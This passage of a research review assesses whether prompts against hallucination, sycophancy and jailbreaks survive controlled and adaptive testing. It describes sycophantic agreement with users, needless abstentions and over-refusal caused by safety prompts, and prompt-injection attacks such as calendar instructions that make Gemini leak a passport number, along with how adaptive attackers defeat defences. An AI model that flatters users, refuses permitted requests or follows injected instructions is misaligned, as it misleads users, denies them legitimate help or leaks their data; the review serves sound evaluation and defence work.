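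Hintsanen compared the instruction with a software gate that withheld an answer when repeated samples disagreed, when rephrasing the question changed the response, or when the answer overlapped little with the supplied text. The gate let through the answers to all ten answerable questions. But it missed most of the cases with contradictory sources, because the models picked one source and kept repeating its answer. Combining the gate with the instruction caught those cases but kept the instruction's needless abstentions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gate also raised abstention on the second test from 62% to 100%.

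*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test, combining 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or no known answer. It measures *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and *precision*, the share of its abstentions that are warranted. A system prompt describing when a model should not answer raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly reducing precision.

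Needless abstentions can increase even when precision is stable. Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions. If a model abstains on 50 of the first and 5 of the second, its precision is 91%. If a prompt raises those numbers to 80 and 8, precision is still 91%, but the model now declines three more answerable questions. A developer needs to know the share of answerable questions declined, which precision does not measure. The grader, a small Llama model that agreed with human labels on 88% of a checked sample, adds some uncertainty.

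Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt addresses the underlying weakness. In their tests, training a model to reason at length made it abstain 24% less on average. The models often noted in their reasoning that information was missing, then answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. If so, an instruction can help by getting a model to act on uncertainty it already represents, but it would not help on questions where the model represents none.

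### What declining costs

A model can decline questions without giving fewer correct answers if it declines only those it would get wrong. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the entities they were asked about accurately. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, a difference that came entirely from Llama declining more often.

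In practice, methods for deciding when to decline are less selective than this. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) compared a training method with two ways of detecting uncertainty as the model answers. One probes whether the model knows the fact, and the other checks whether repeated answers agree. Both detection methods reduced wrong answers mainly by abstaining, and both also substantially reduced correct answers.

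A prompt's effect also depends on how often the model declines without it. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions in *KGHaluBench* without being told to be cautious. An instruction that helps a model that almost never declines could make these two withhold many more answers they know. A tester who looks only at the error rate would count that as an improvement, as with safety prompts that lower a model's refusal criterion.

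### Which tests the prompts have faced

The table applies the report's four tests to the main claims and adds what each study found about withheld answers.

| Prompt | Control or ablation | Reworded | Models | Repeated by another team | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification | Steps varied, but no control with equal calls | No | One in 2023, four in 2026 | Yes, with little or no gain on chemistry | Over a third on lists, few in biographies |
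| Warning about false details | No | No | Six, then GPT-5 | Only by an overlapping team | Not measured |
| Hintsanen's abstention instruction | Compared with a gate, but no control prompt | No | Three, all from OpenAI | None known | 1 of 10 for two models |
| *AbstentionBench* system prompt | No | No | Ordinary and reasoning models | None known | No significant loss of precision |

The cautions and abstention prompts have held up best when tested on different models. They reduced errors on models of different ages and, in the medical study, from different developers, though the size of the effect varied widely. They are therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of one model. None of these studies reworded its instruction, so each result has been shown only for the exact wording used. Hintsanen's gate rephrases the user's question, which doesn't test whether rewording the instruction changes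 the result.

Control prompts are also missing. Added text alone seems unlikely to explain a drop from 65% to 7.67%, but it could explain part of a smaller effect. *I-CALM* (2026) combines stated payoffs for answering or abstaining with norms about truthfulness and humility. A factorial design would show whether both are necessary.

Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, had six models summarise eight abstracts from yeast research. They tested two instructions with more detail, as well as repeating one or two key sentences from the abstract at the end of the prompt. As a control, they repeated randomly chosen sentences instead. The paper's own abstract reports significant gains only from repetition, and these included gains from repeating random sentences. The benefit therefore did not depend on choosing the important sentences.

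That study is weak evidence about hallucination because it measured how closely a summary matched the words and meaning of the abstract. A model that copies a repeated sentence will score higher on shared words without being any more truthful. One of the detailed instructions asked for a concise abstract and the other for particular section headings, but neither told the model to avoid unsupported claims. Their failure to stand out is therefore weak evidence about how well an explicit instruction to stay with the source would work.

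### Percentages without their conditions

Review articles often reduce such results to a single figure. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviews 44 studies. Its results table lists a 20–35% reduction in hallucinations for methods in which a model reflects on its own output, but its text gives the same range as an improvement in factual accuracy.

A 25% reduction in hallucinations, a 25% increase in accuracy and an increase of 25 percentage points are different quantities. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and hallucinates on the rest. Its accuracy would rise to 70% in the first case, 75% in the second and 85% in the third. The same problem affects other rows of the table. For human review of a model's output, the table lists 85–95% as a reduction in hallucinations, but the text gives it as a level of accuracy. For red teaming, in which experts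 try to provoke errors, the table lists a 20–40% reduction in hallucinations, but the abstract describes it as an improvement in detecting them.

Basu and Huynh did not pool the results because, as they acknowledge, the studies defined their outcomes differently. They rated only 11 of the 44 as high quality. Seven of the 44 were themselves systematic reviews, so some figures may come from another summary rather than the original study. They write that Chain-of-Verification performed best among the self-reflection methods, but they don't name the models or tasks behind that judgement. Their search ended in April 2025, more than a year before Polat and colleagues found that Chain-of-Verification left most chemistry errors uncorrected.

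## Do prompts that reduce sycophancy keep working under test?

The simplest prompt against sycophancy, telling the model not to be sycophantic, is unreliable. In tests from 2025 and 2026, such instructions helped some models, did little for others and made a few worse. Rewriting the user's message or having the model reason before it answers worked better in most direct comparisons. But few of these tests checked whether a model that agrees less often with users also starts rejecting true claims.

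### Rewriting a statement as a question

Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, used GPT-5 to generate 40 yes/no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether pineapple is an acceptable pizza topping in Italian cuisine. Each question had ten matching statements, for 440 prompts in total. The statements varied in certainty (from a plain assertion to "I am convinced that"), which side they supported, and whether they were worded as "I" or about "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to every prompt ten times. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each response from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement, for a total between 0 and 15.

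Questions drew almost no sycophancy. Responses to statements scored higher by 24% of the scale, and scores rose with the user's certainty. This suggested the mitigation of having a model turn the statement into a question. The same model then answers the question (one-step), or a second model does (two-step).

The control prompt told the model to repeat the user's statement in quotation marks and then respond to it. The plain instruction gave the same steps and added only the words "without being sycophantic".

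| Condition | Estimate | Share of responses above a level that half of control responses exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.13 | 50% |
| Plain instruction | 0.51 | 35% |
| One-step rewriting | 0.16 | 27% |
| Two-step rewriting | −0.55 | 16% |

The estimates are in log-odds, relative to the average of all conditions, so the negative value means less sycophancy than average, not that the model contradicted users. The last column converts the differences between estimates into percentages.

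The control makes this an unusually clean test of the plain instruction, because three added words account for the whole difference. It also rules out the repetition and the numbered steps as the cause of the one-step effect. Two-step rewriting is harder to interpret. It may work best because the second model never receives the user's statement, but the extra model call could also contribute. Dubois and colleagues describe no control in which one model passes the statement to another unchanged.

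An instruction can work better than changing the input. Having the model rewrite "I believe" as "the user believes" lowered the estimate for first-person statements from 1.42 to 1.19, while the plain instruction lowered it to 0.73.

The grading may favour rewriting. A response to a neutral question has no stated opinion to agree with, so a low score for excessive agreement is partly built into the grading. In the control and one-step conditions, each response also opens with the quoted statement or question, so the grader can tell the conditions apart. The rewriting was also uneven. "Shorter hospital stays do not lead to better recovery" became a neutral question, but "Lionel Messi is not the greatest footballer of all time" became "Is Lionel Messi not the greatest footballer of all time?", which still hints at the user's view.

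The published intervals, about 0.03 either way, are too narrow. The statistical model has no term for individual questions and treats the two graders' scores for one response as separate data. The mitigation tests also used only 176 prompts per condition, which is what 16 questions in 11 versions would give, so the comparison may have used only 16 questions instead of 40. The effects are large enough that their direction probably holds, but their size is much less certain than the intervals suggest. The estimates average over the three models, so they don't show whether each model benefited.

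Dubois and colleagues varied the user's wording thoroughly but tried only one wording of the plain instruction and one of the rewriting prompt. A plain instruction longer than three words might have worked better. They list what remains to be tested: longer conversations, messages written by people, questions with a correct answer, deployed products, and effects on helpfulness and empathy.

### Considering the opposite opinion

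Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, compared a plain instruction with a procedure that has the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. Their measure needs neither a grader nor a correct answer. They ask a question such as "Do video games make kids smarter?" twice, adding "It is certainly the case" one time and "It is certainly not the case" the other. Over many questions, the score is

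$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{user suggests yes})+\tau}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{user suggests no})+\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A model that ignores the suggestion scores 0, and one that moves against it scores below 0. If a model says yes 80% of the time when the user suggests yes and 40% when the user suggests no, $S$ is 0.30.

The score depends on which answer is used as the reference. If "no" were the reference answer, the same behaviour would give 60% against 20%, and $S$ would be 0.48. The score also becomes very large when the lower probability is near zero. Mistral Large 3 reached 5.97 in one condition, which is possible only if it almost never gave the reference answer when the user suggested the other one. $S$ is therefore better for detecting whether a mitigation moves a model's score towards zero than for comparing amounts of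 sycophancy.

The plain instruction was not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. On debate questions, it moved the sycophancy scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 closer to zero, but it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 towards contradicting the user. It helped least when users sounded certain, which is when most models were most sycophantic.

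The counterfactual procedure did better. The table gives scores for suggestions made with high certainty. Its starting scores are averages over four sentence types.

| Model | No mitigation | Counterfactual procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

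The paper's text gives different starting scores for Llama (0.56) and Opus (1.40), but the direction is the same. Averages near zero can also be misleading because opposite shifts can cancel out. At medium certainty and with no mitigation, Haiku averaged 0.00, but it scored 0.32 when the user phrased the suggestion as a command and −0.39 when the user phrased it as a leading question.

The counterfactual prompt kept the line "Do not be sycophantic" and added ten worked examples and five steps of reasoning, while the plain instruction allowed the model only one token of output. The comparison therefore does not show that considering the opposite opinion caused the improvement. To find the cause, a tester would need one condition with the instruction and room to reason, and another with ten examples of ordinary reasoning that never mention the opposite view.

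The examples give reason to doubt the explanation. In five of them, the user says that a claim is not true, but the first reasoning step describes the user as suggesting that it might be true. The procedure worked despite this error, so the logic of that step may matter little. The model's first answer also contradicts the user in all ten examples. The final answers agree with the user in five cases and disagree in five, but the first answers could still teach a model to start by disagreeing. That would fit Haiku's results at medium certainty, where the procedure moved its average from 0.00 to −0.24.

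Models did not reach zero by always giving the same answer. Claude Sonnet, for example, said yes 58.5% of the time. The debate examples also reduced sycophancy for most models on two other tasks, judging moral conflicts and choosing the better of two responses. But when choosing between responses, Gemma became more sycophantic at medium certainty and Haiku again overcorrected.

Bhalla and Gligorić's results only partly agree with Dubois and colleagues' finding that questions draw less sycophancy. Suggestions phrased as questions often had the least influence. For Gemma on debate questions, "Isn't it certainly the case?" scored 0.23, compared with 1.27 for "It is certainly the case". But when choosing between two responses, Gemma followed confident leading questions more than confident statements. The study also added these leading questions to a neutral one, and did not test replacing an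 opinion with a neutral question, as the rewriting procedure does.

### Long instructions tailored to each model

A longer, more specific instruction might work if three words are too weak. In *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2025) tested this on 75 dilemmas, each with two ready-made replies, one that flatters or placates the user and one that reasons independently. The model must choose the reply that human annotators preferred. Pandey and colleagues sorted each model's mistakes into types, such as favouring polite or evasive replies, and wrote a preamble of several paragraphs to counter that model's usual mistakes.

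The paper's introduction states that these preambles reduce overt sycophancy, but its results section calls them largely detrimental. The data support the results section. Accuracy fell for six of the twelve models, stayed the same for four and rose for two. Gemma 2 27B dropped from 93% to 61%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 88% to 79%. Mixtral rose from 96% to 97%, a difference of one item. GPT-OSS 120B rose from 16% to 23%, but most of its earlier failures came from not answering with a single letter, a format its preamble stressed.

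Pandey and colleagues do not explain the contradiction. It may come from their reporting each type of mistake as a share of a changing total. Gemma's preamble targeted evasive replies. The share of its mistakes due to evasiveness fell from 60% to 28%, but the number rose from three to eight because Gemma's total mistakes rose from five to 29.

The preamble may have caused the damage by overcorrecting. It told Gemma to penalize phrases such as "it depends" and "consider both sides", but balanced trade-offs earned top marks under the annotators' scoring guide. A model that followed the preamble closely would sometimes reject the better reply for being balanced.

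The test favoured the preambles because Pandey and colleagues had designed them from mistakes on the same 75 items, but the preambles still failed. Gemma's preamble was based on five mistakes. The experiment had no control preamble of equal length, so distraction by a long prompt could explain part of the drop. It also tested how models judge other replies, which is weak evidence about what they would write themselves.

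### Pushback after the model has answered

These tests each use one user message, but in conversation, sycophancy often appears later, when the user doubts an answer. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) had three models answer multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. They then added one of four kinds of pushback, such as "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer." None of the pushback named another answer or gave evidence.

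The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer and by how many percentage points each mitigation raised or lowered that rate. Each cell lists the result for questions about common misconceptions before the slash and the result for general knowledge questions after it.

| Model | No mitigation | Plain instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% / 64% | +4 / −4 | −22 / −28 | −23 / −23 |
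| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35% / 42% | −13 / −26 | −25 / −33 | −27 / −34 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 21% / 23% | −16 / −14 | −15 / −13 | −18 / −16 |

The plain instruction told the model to answer from its own knowledge and not to change its answer "simply because someone disagrees". It had almost no effect on Llama but worked well for GPT 5.4 mini, where it slightly outperformed step-by-step reasoning on both sets. The paper's summary that reasoning beats instructions is too broad, since reasoning had a large advantage only for the two small open models.

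Some of that advantage may come from better answers rather than greater resistance to pressure. Without pushback, reasoning in English raised GPT 5.4 mini's accuracy on general knowledge from 79.5% to 87.8%, though it made no such difference on the misconceptions.

A fourth mitigation was meant to put the pressure in the third person, but the prompt included a statement that others thought the answer might be wrong and a request to reconsider. This extra pushback probably explains why Llama abandoned its correct general-knowledge answers 14 points more often, so the poor result is weak evidence about third-person framing.

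Language affected sycophancy as much as the mitigation did. On the misconceptions, Qwen abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English but only 10% in Japanese. The mitigation results average over all six languages, so a developer cannot tell from them whether a prompt that works in English also works in Japanese.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an instruction's wording matters. It uses two system prompts, one "reflective" and one "assertive". The reflective prompt tells the model to avoid being overly agreeable, consider whether a claim is correct and point out errors gently. The assertive prompt is longer and firmer, and tells the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses, say clearly when the user is wrong and not give in to mere pushback. The table shows how often two small models gave up a correct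 answer.

| User's approach | Model | No prompt | Reflective | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a wrong answer or expresses doubt | Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 22% | 43% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 48% | 44% |
| Pushes back after the answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 25% | 47% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Gives an argument for a wrong answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 79% | 90% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 72% | 70% | 75% |

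For simple suggestions and doubts, the reflective prompt was much better on Llama and the assertive one somewhat better on Qwen. A developer who tested the prompts on only one of these models would have chosen the worse prompt for the other. Neither prompt helped much once the user offered an argument, even a bad one. The two prompts differ in content and length as well as wording, so comparing them is not a strict paraphrase test.

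Shapira and colleagues also reworded the user's claims. The reflective prompt lowered Llama's sycophancy rate from 58% to 30% with close paraphrases, and from 54% to 27% with more natural phrasing. These reductions of 28 and 27 points were about three-quarters of the original 36.

The prompts lowered accuracy on trivia questions that contained no user opinion. Llama's accuracy fell from 62% to 37% with the reflective prompt and to 54% with the assertive one, and Qwen's fell from 40% to 22% and 20%, respectively. Scores on a harder knowledge test barely changed, so the prompts may have affected the models' knowledge less than the way they expressed their answers. A test that measured only sycophancy would have missed the drop in trivia accuracy.

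Both studies test only a single challenge. They do not measure the pressure from a user who returns to the same point ten times or becomes upset over a long conversation. Single-message tests are only a rough substitute even for one challenge. For the same question and suggested wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between whether models adopted the answer in a first message and whether they adopted it after pushback.

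### Why the studies disagree

The five studies count different things as sycophancy.

| Study | What the model produces | What counts as sycophancy | Is there a right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 150–200 words | A grader's score for five signs | No |
| Bhalla and Gligorić | Yes or no | Answers that move with the user's opinion | No |
| Pandey and colleagues | A choice between two replies | Choosing the reply that annotators rejected | By annotators' judgement |
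| Pokharel and Agrawal | A multiple-choice answer | Abandoning a correct answer after pushback | Yes |
| Shapira and colleagues | Mostly a multiple-choice answer | Giving up a correct answer | Yes |

A prompt can reduce one of these behaviours and leave another unchanged. Shapira and colleagues ran their two prompts on further tests with the same two models. Both prompts made feedback on users' work less positive. With the reflective prompt, for instance, the share of overly positive feedback from Llama fell from 49% to 25%. Another test measured validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing in open-ended replies to personal problems. On that test, the average stayed between 92% and 97% for both models with or without a prompt. Two teams could therefore test the same prompt on the same model and correctly reach opposite conclusions because they measured different behaviours.

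The answer format also affects how much sycophancy a test detects. A one-letter answer cannot contain the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to change GPT-4o's prompt in 2025. Forced choice can also exaggerate sycophancy. A model writing freely about whether cancel culture promotes accountability can present both sides and barely change its text when the user expresses a view. If it must answer yes or no and finds the two about equally plausible, the same slight influence can reverse its answer. Huang and Zhang's moral stories had this effect on Claude Sonnet 5.

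These differences limit what the studies can show about replication. Several teams have tried a plain instruction, and there is good evidence that its effect varies across models. Question rewriting has a large effect in the Institute's experiment, but none of the other four studies reran it, so they don't show whether that effect replicates.

### When a model agrees too little

*Overcorrection* occurs when a mitigation makes a model reject true statements or good evidence. The model may become contrarian, contradicting users even when they are right, or stubborn, keeping its answer whatever anyone tells it. Both kinds of model score well on a test where the user is always wrong.

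Shapira and colleagues found signs of stubbornness in current models. They measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user or by a source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. On half of the questions, the model was wrong at first and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the reliable source's answer 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Testing only the user's suggestions would make Opus look much less sycophantic than Sonnet, without showing that Opus also resisted reliable sources.

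Anti-sycophancy prompts made models agree less with users, but they also made models less responsive to reliable sources, even though the prompts mentioned only the user. Across the four frontier models, the drops in agreement with users and with sources had a correlation of 0.87. Ma and colleagues found a similar side effect when they trained a model to resist pushback, so the problem is not specific to prompts.

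A measure of success can also count overcorrection as improvement. When Pokharel and Agrawal's models changed a wrong answer, they switched to the right one 40–45% of the time. The mitigations reduced the rate at which models changed wrong answers by up to 23 points, and the paper counts the whole reduction as an improvement. Many of the corrections were probably luck, since the pushback contained no evidence, but users would still have lost them.

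A test can detect overcorrection by including true claims as well as false ones. For each question with a known answer, the tester writes one version in which the user asserts the right answer and another in which the user asserts a wrong one. If $A_T$ is the share of true claims the model accepts and $A_F$ the share of false ones, then $d' = z(A_T) - z(A_F)$ measures how well the model tells true claims from false ones, just as $d'$ did for harmful and harmless requests. The figures below are invented.

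| Condition | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 90% | 40% | 1.53 |
| Prompt R | 70% | 15% | 1.56 |
| Prompt S | 90% | 15% | 2.32 |

If the test used only false claims, R and S would tie at 15%. The results on true claims show that R mainly makes the model agree less, while S makes it better at judging what users tell it.

Testers can detect a contrarian model by making true claims about questions it already answers correctly and checking whether it disagrees. To detect a stubborn model, they need questions it gets wrong and must give it a reason to change its answer. Shapira and colleagues point out that an unsupported claim may be true by chance, so a model that doesn't adopt it has not necessarily made a mistake. The fairest test gives the model a well-supported correction and checks whether it still updates with the mitigation in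 place.

Bhalla and Gligorić checked whether a model using their counterfactual procedure still responds to evidence. They added evidence for or against the claim to 100 debate questions, and the model did respond to it. But they tested only Claude Sonnet, with evidence it had written itself, and not Haiku, the model that overcorrected most.

Two-step question rewriting needs this check more than any other procedure here, because the answering model receives only the first model's rewrite. If a user writes "I'm convinced this drug is making me dizzy, because it stopped when I skipped a dose", the first model might reduce the message to "Does this drug cause dizziness?" That could improve the sycophancy score while removing the evidence the answering model needed, that the dizziness stopped when the user skipped a dose.

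## Do prompts that defend against jailbreaks keep working under test?

Most prompt defences stop far fewer attacks when the attacker can adapt to them than when the attacks come from a fixed list. Two defences have kept much of their effect in adaptive tests: putting a warning at the end of the prompt and repeating the user's task. Most of this evidence is about prompt injection, where the attack is in material the model reads, rather than jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

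### What the defences add

*Self-reminder* puts a sentence about responsible behaviour before the user's message and another after it. The usual version, which *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reproduces, tells the model that it "should not generate harmful or misleading content!" Xie and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and reported that it cut the success rate of jailbreaks against ChatGPT from 67% to 19%.

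*Optimised safety text* is a string of tokens that a program finds, used in place of a hand-written sentence. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) proposed Robust Prompt Optimization, in which the program searches for a string that makes refusal likely under attack and the developer adds it to every input. They reported attack success rates of 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama 2. The string need not form a readable sentence, so a paraphrase test makes little sense for it.

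The other two defences are for prompt injection. *Spotlighting* marks untrusted text, for instance by inserting a special symbol throughout it, and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Hines and colleagues (2024) reported that spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%. *Sandwiching* puts the untrusted text between trusted reminders of the user's request.

All these results date from 2023 and 2024, and later tests of self-reminder by other teams have been less favourable. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. The models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases on average. Nakao and Takemoto tried self-reminder on models with high violation rates, and it reduced those rates only modestly. The instructions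 contained no jailbreak, so this does not replicate the 2023 experiment. The self-reminder test also covered only unsafe models, which may have little safety training for a reminder to activate.

Self-reminder can also make a model refuse too much. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports high refusal rates for Llama on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look risky. Some of self-reminder's success against jailbreaks may therefore come from making the model refuse more readily, rather than making it better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

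### Why an opponent changes the test

People who ask a model about chemistry or video games are not looking for the wording that makes it fail. Attackers are, and they can drop whatever does not work. If attack $j$ on a list of $m$ attacks succeeds at rate $r_j$, then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} r_j \;\le\; \max_j r_j \;\le\; r^*$$

where $r^*$ is the success rate of the best attack anyone could find, on the list or not. A fixed test usually reports the average on the left, but a determined attacker's success depends on $r^*$. An adaptive evaluation tries to get closer to $r^*$ by building new attacks with the defence in place. It can still only give a lower bound, because a more skilled or patient attacker might do better.

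Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that prompt defences with nearly perfect results on fixed tests failed in most trials against adaptive attackers.

### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

Developers have published similar results about their own models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions planted in a calendar event could make Gemini 2.0 leak a user's passport number. The team used three automated methods to generate attacks. In the fixed test, the methods developed attacks against an undefended model, and the team then tried those attacks with the defence on. In the adaptive test, the methods developed attacks against the defended model itself. The team measured each attack on 500 conversations. Without a defence, the three methods succeeded 96.8% to 100% of the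 time.

The table gives the average and the highest success rate over the three methods for the defences that change the prompt.

| Defence | Fixed: average | Fixed: highest | Adaptive: average | Adaptive: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description and examples of attacks, before the untrusted text | 49% | 68% | 75% | 98% |
| Spotlighting | 35% | 75% | 76% | 82% |
| Rewording the untrusted text with another model | 49% | 77% | 44% | 95% |
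| Warning after the untrusted text | 2% | 6% | 6% | 11% |

An average attack success rate can be misleading, because an attacker would use the method that works best. Under adaptive attack, the average success rate against rewording fell slightly, from 49% to 44%, but the best method's success rate rose from 77% to 95%.

Adaptive attacks matched or beat fixed ones in 16 of 24 comparisons across the study's eight defences, four of which try to detect attacks. In the other eight comparisons, where fixed attacks did better, Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence made the automated search harder without making the model safer. A tester should therefore run both kinds of test and report the higher rate.

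Each percentage comes from 500 conversations, so it is fairly precise, but only for the attack text that was tested. In the adaptive test, one method never succeeded against the warning, so by the rule of three, the success rate of its attack text is below about 0.6%. That limit doesn't apply to attacks from other methods, one of which succeeded 10.8% of the time.

The warning did much better than the description with examples. Shi and colleagues attribute this mainly to position, since models received the warning after the untrusted text and the description before it. But the two also differ in content, since the warning told the model not to reveal private information, which is exactly what the attacks were designed to make it do.

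A separate ablation on the older Gemini 1.5 Flash better isolates the effect of position. With no defence, attacks from one method succeeded 98.4% of the time. Adding a description of prompt injection to the system prompt barely changed the rate (98.2%), but placing the description after the untrusted email lowered it to 63.4%, so position clearly matters. Adding one example there lowered the rate further, to 19.8%. However, the later placement also lowered an automatic quality score for summaries of ordinary emails, from 0.29 to 0.20 with the description alone and to 0.12 with the example.

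Shi and colleagues think the warning probably overfits their simple setting, in which an attacker needs only one extra action from the model, and that it may fail against more complex attacks. It may also be hard to use in products, because users sometimes want a model to share private data with someone they trust. The team measured summary quality under the other three prompt defences but not under the warning, which was the most successful, so the warning's effect on summary quality is unknown.

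### A smaller gap on two open models

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared fixed and adaptive tests of seven existing defences on two small open models. The fixed test had 420 cases, in which an agent worked on a task such as banking or travel booking. The adaptive test had only 40 because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run. The researchers took the highest attack success rate against each defence and averaged these rates across all seven. On Qwen3 4B, the average rose from 21.7% in the fixed test to 41.8% in the adaptive one, and on Llama 3.1 8B it rose by 11.5 points.

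Very little of that rise comes from the prompt defences. Each cell in the table gives the highest success rate among fixed attacks, then the highest among adaptive attacks.

| Defence | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% → 57.5% | 30.5% → 35.0% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% → 52.5% | 19.3% → 20.0% |
| Sandwiching | 25.5% → 27.5% | 10.0% → 10.0% |

The five other defences filter inputs, set traps for attacks or retrain the model. They had looked much stronger in the fixed test, but adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against them by an average of 26 points on Qwen. For PIGuard, a filter, the rate rose from 5.7% to 50%. A developer choosing by fixed score would have preferred PIGuard to sandwiching, even though sandwiching did better under adaptive attack.

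Attack success also rose in the row without a defence, which serves as a useful control because the attackers had no defence to adapt to. The rise was 11.3 points on Qwen and 4.5 on Llama. Part of it comes from how He and colleagues chose the 40 cases, since they picked ones in which the undefended model was already vulnerable. Stronger attacks probably explain some of the rest. Success against spotlighting and sandwiching rose by less than it did in the control, so there is no sign in the data that adapting to either defence gave attackers an extra advantage.

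But the sample is too small to rule one out. With 40 cases, the 27.5% for sandwiching has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The attackers also had modest query budgets. Four of the six adaptive methods were limited to 80 to 260 queries per case, whereas Shi and colleagues used about 1,000 to 175,000 queries to build each adaptive attack on prompt defences. Those attacks had to work across many conversations instead of one, so the budgets are not directly comparable, but a larger budget could still have widened the gap.

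Sandwiching roughly halved the average success rate across all attacks on both models, in both the fixed and adaptive tests. Spotlighting lowered it by only a few points. Spotlighting's weak results here and in the Gemini tests are hard to reconcile with the original success rate of under 2%. The three teams used different models, attacks and versions of the method, so this failed conceptual replication does not prove that the original figure was wrong.

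### Pairing each attack with its plain request

A model's success rate under attack mixes two things: how often it gives harmful help anyway, and how much the attack adds. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, separate them. MLCommons is an industry and academic consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems. Its benchmark sends each of 264 harmful requests to a system in plain form, then sends versions of the same request changed by known jailbreak techniques. The *Resilience Gap* is

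$$\text{RG} = \text{safe-response rate on plain requests} - \text{safe-response rate under attack}$$

Both halves use the same requests, settings and graders. The definition of a harmful response comes from MLCommons' existing safety benchmark and was not written for the jailbreak study. A shared classification of attacks shows which kinds a test covers. The exact attacks stay secret, so developers cannot tune their models to them.

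Across eight open models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% on plain requests to 18.7% under attack. For violent crimes, it rose from 1.6% to 16.7%. Good behaviour on plain requests is therefore a poor predictor of behaviour under attack, although the 1.6% represents only three of 192 responses.

The absolute rates are unreliable because the grader made many errors. On responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because a grader that flagged 37.9% of safe responses could not produce an overall rate of 18.7%. The labelled responses all came from jailbreak attempts and may have been harder to grade. Three models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than on plain requests. Maple and colleagues say this could reflect real robustness, grading errors, failure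 to understand the altered request, or refusal of anything that looks like a jailbreak.

The benchmark tested no prompt defences, but its pairing of plain requests with attacks suits them well. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, that a defence should be credited only for the safety it adds to what is built into the model. To measure that, a tester would run both halves of the benchmark with and without the defence and report all four rates of unsafe responses. Reporting only the gap between the plain and attack rates can mislead. For example, if a safety prompt cuts unsafe responses from 10% to 2% on plain requests and from 20% to 14% under attack, the gap widens from 10 to 12 points even though the model has become safer in both conditions.

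Even with this design, the test would still be fixed. The benchmark covers single messages and known techniques, and nobody adjusts the attacks to the system under test.

### The rest of the prompt

A defence tested alone may behave differently in a product, where it sits among other instructions. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the jailbreaks fixed and changed only an ordinary system prompt that gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. One of the personalities raised the success rate of one kind of attack on Llama 2 7B from 2% with the default setup to 58%. For another kind of attack, on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell from 54% to as low as 2%. Without a jailbreak, the models gave no harmful help under any of the prompts.

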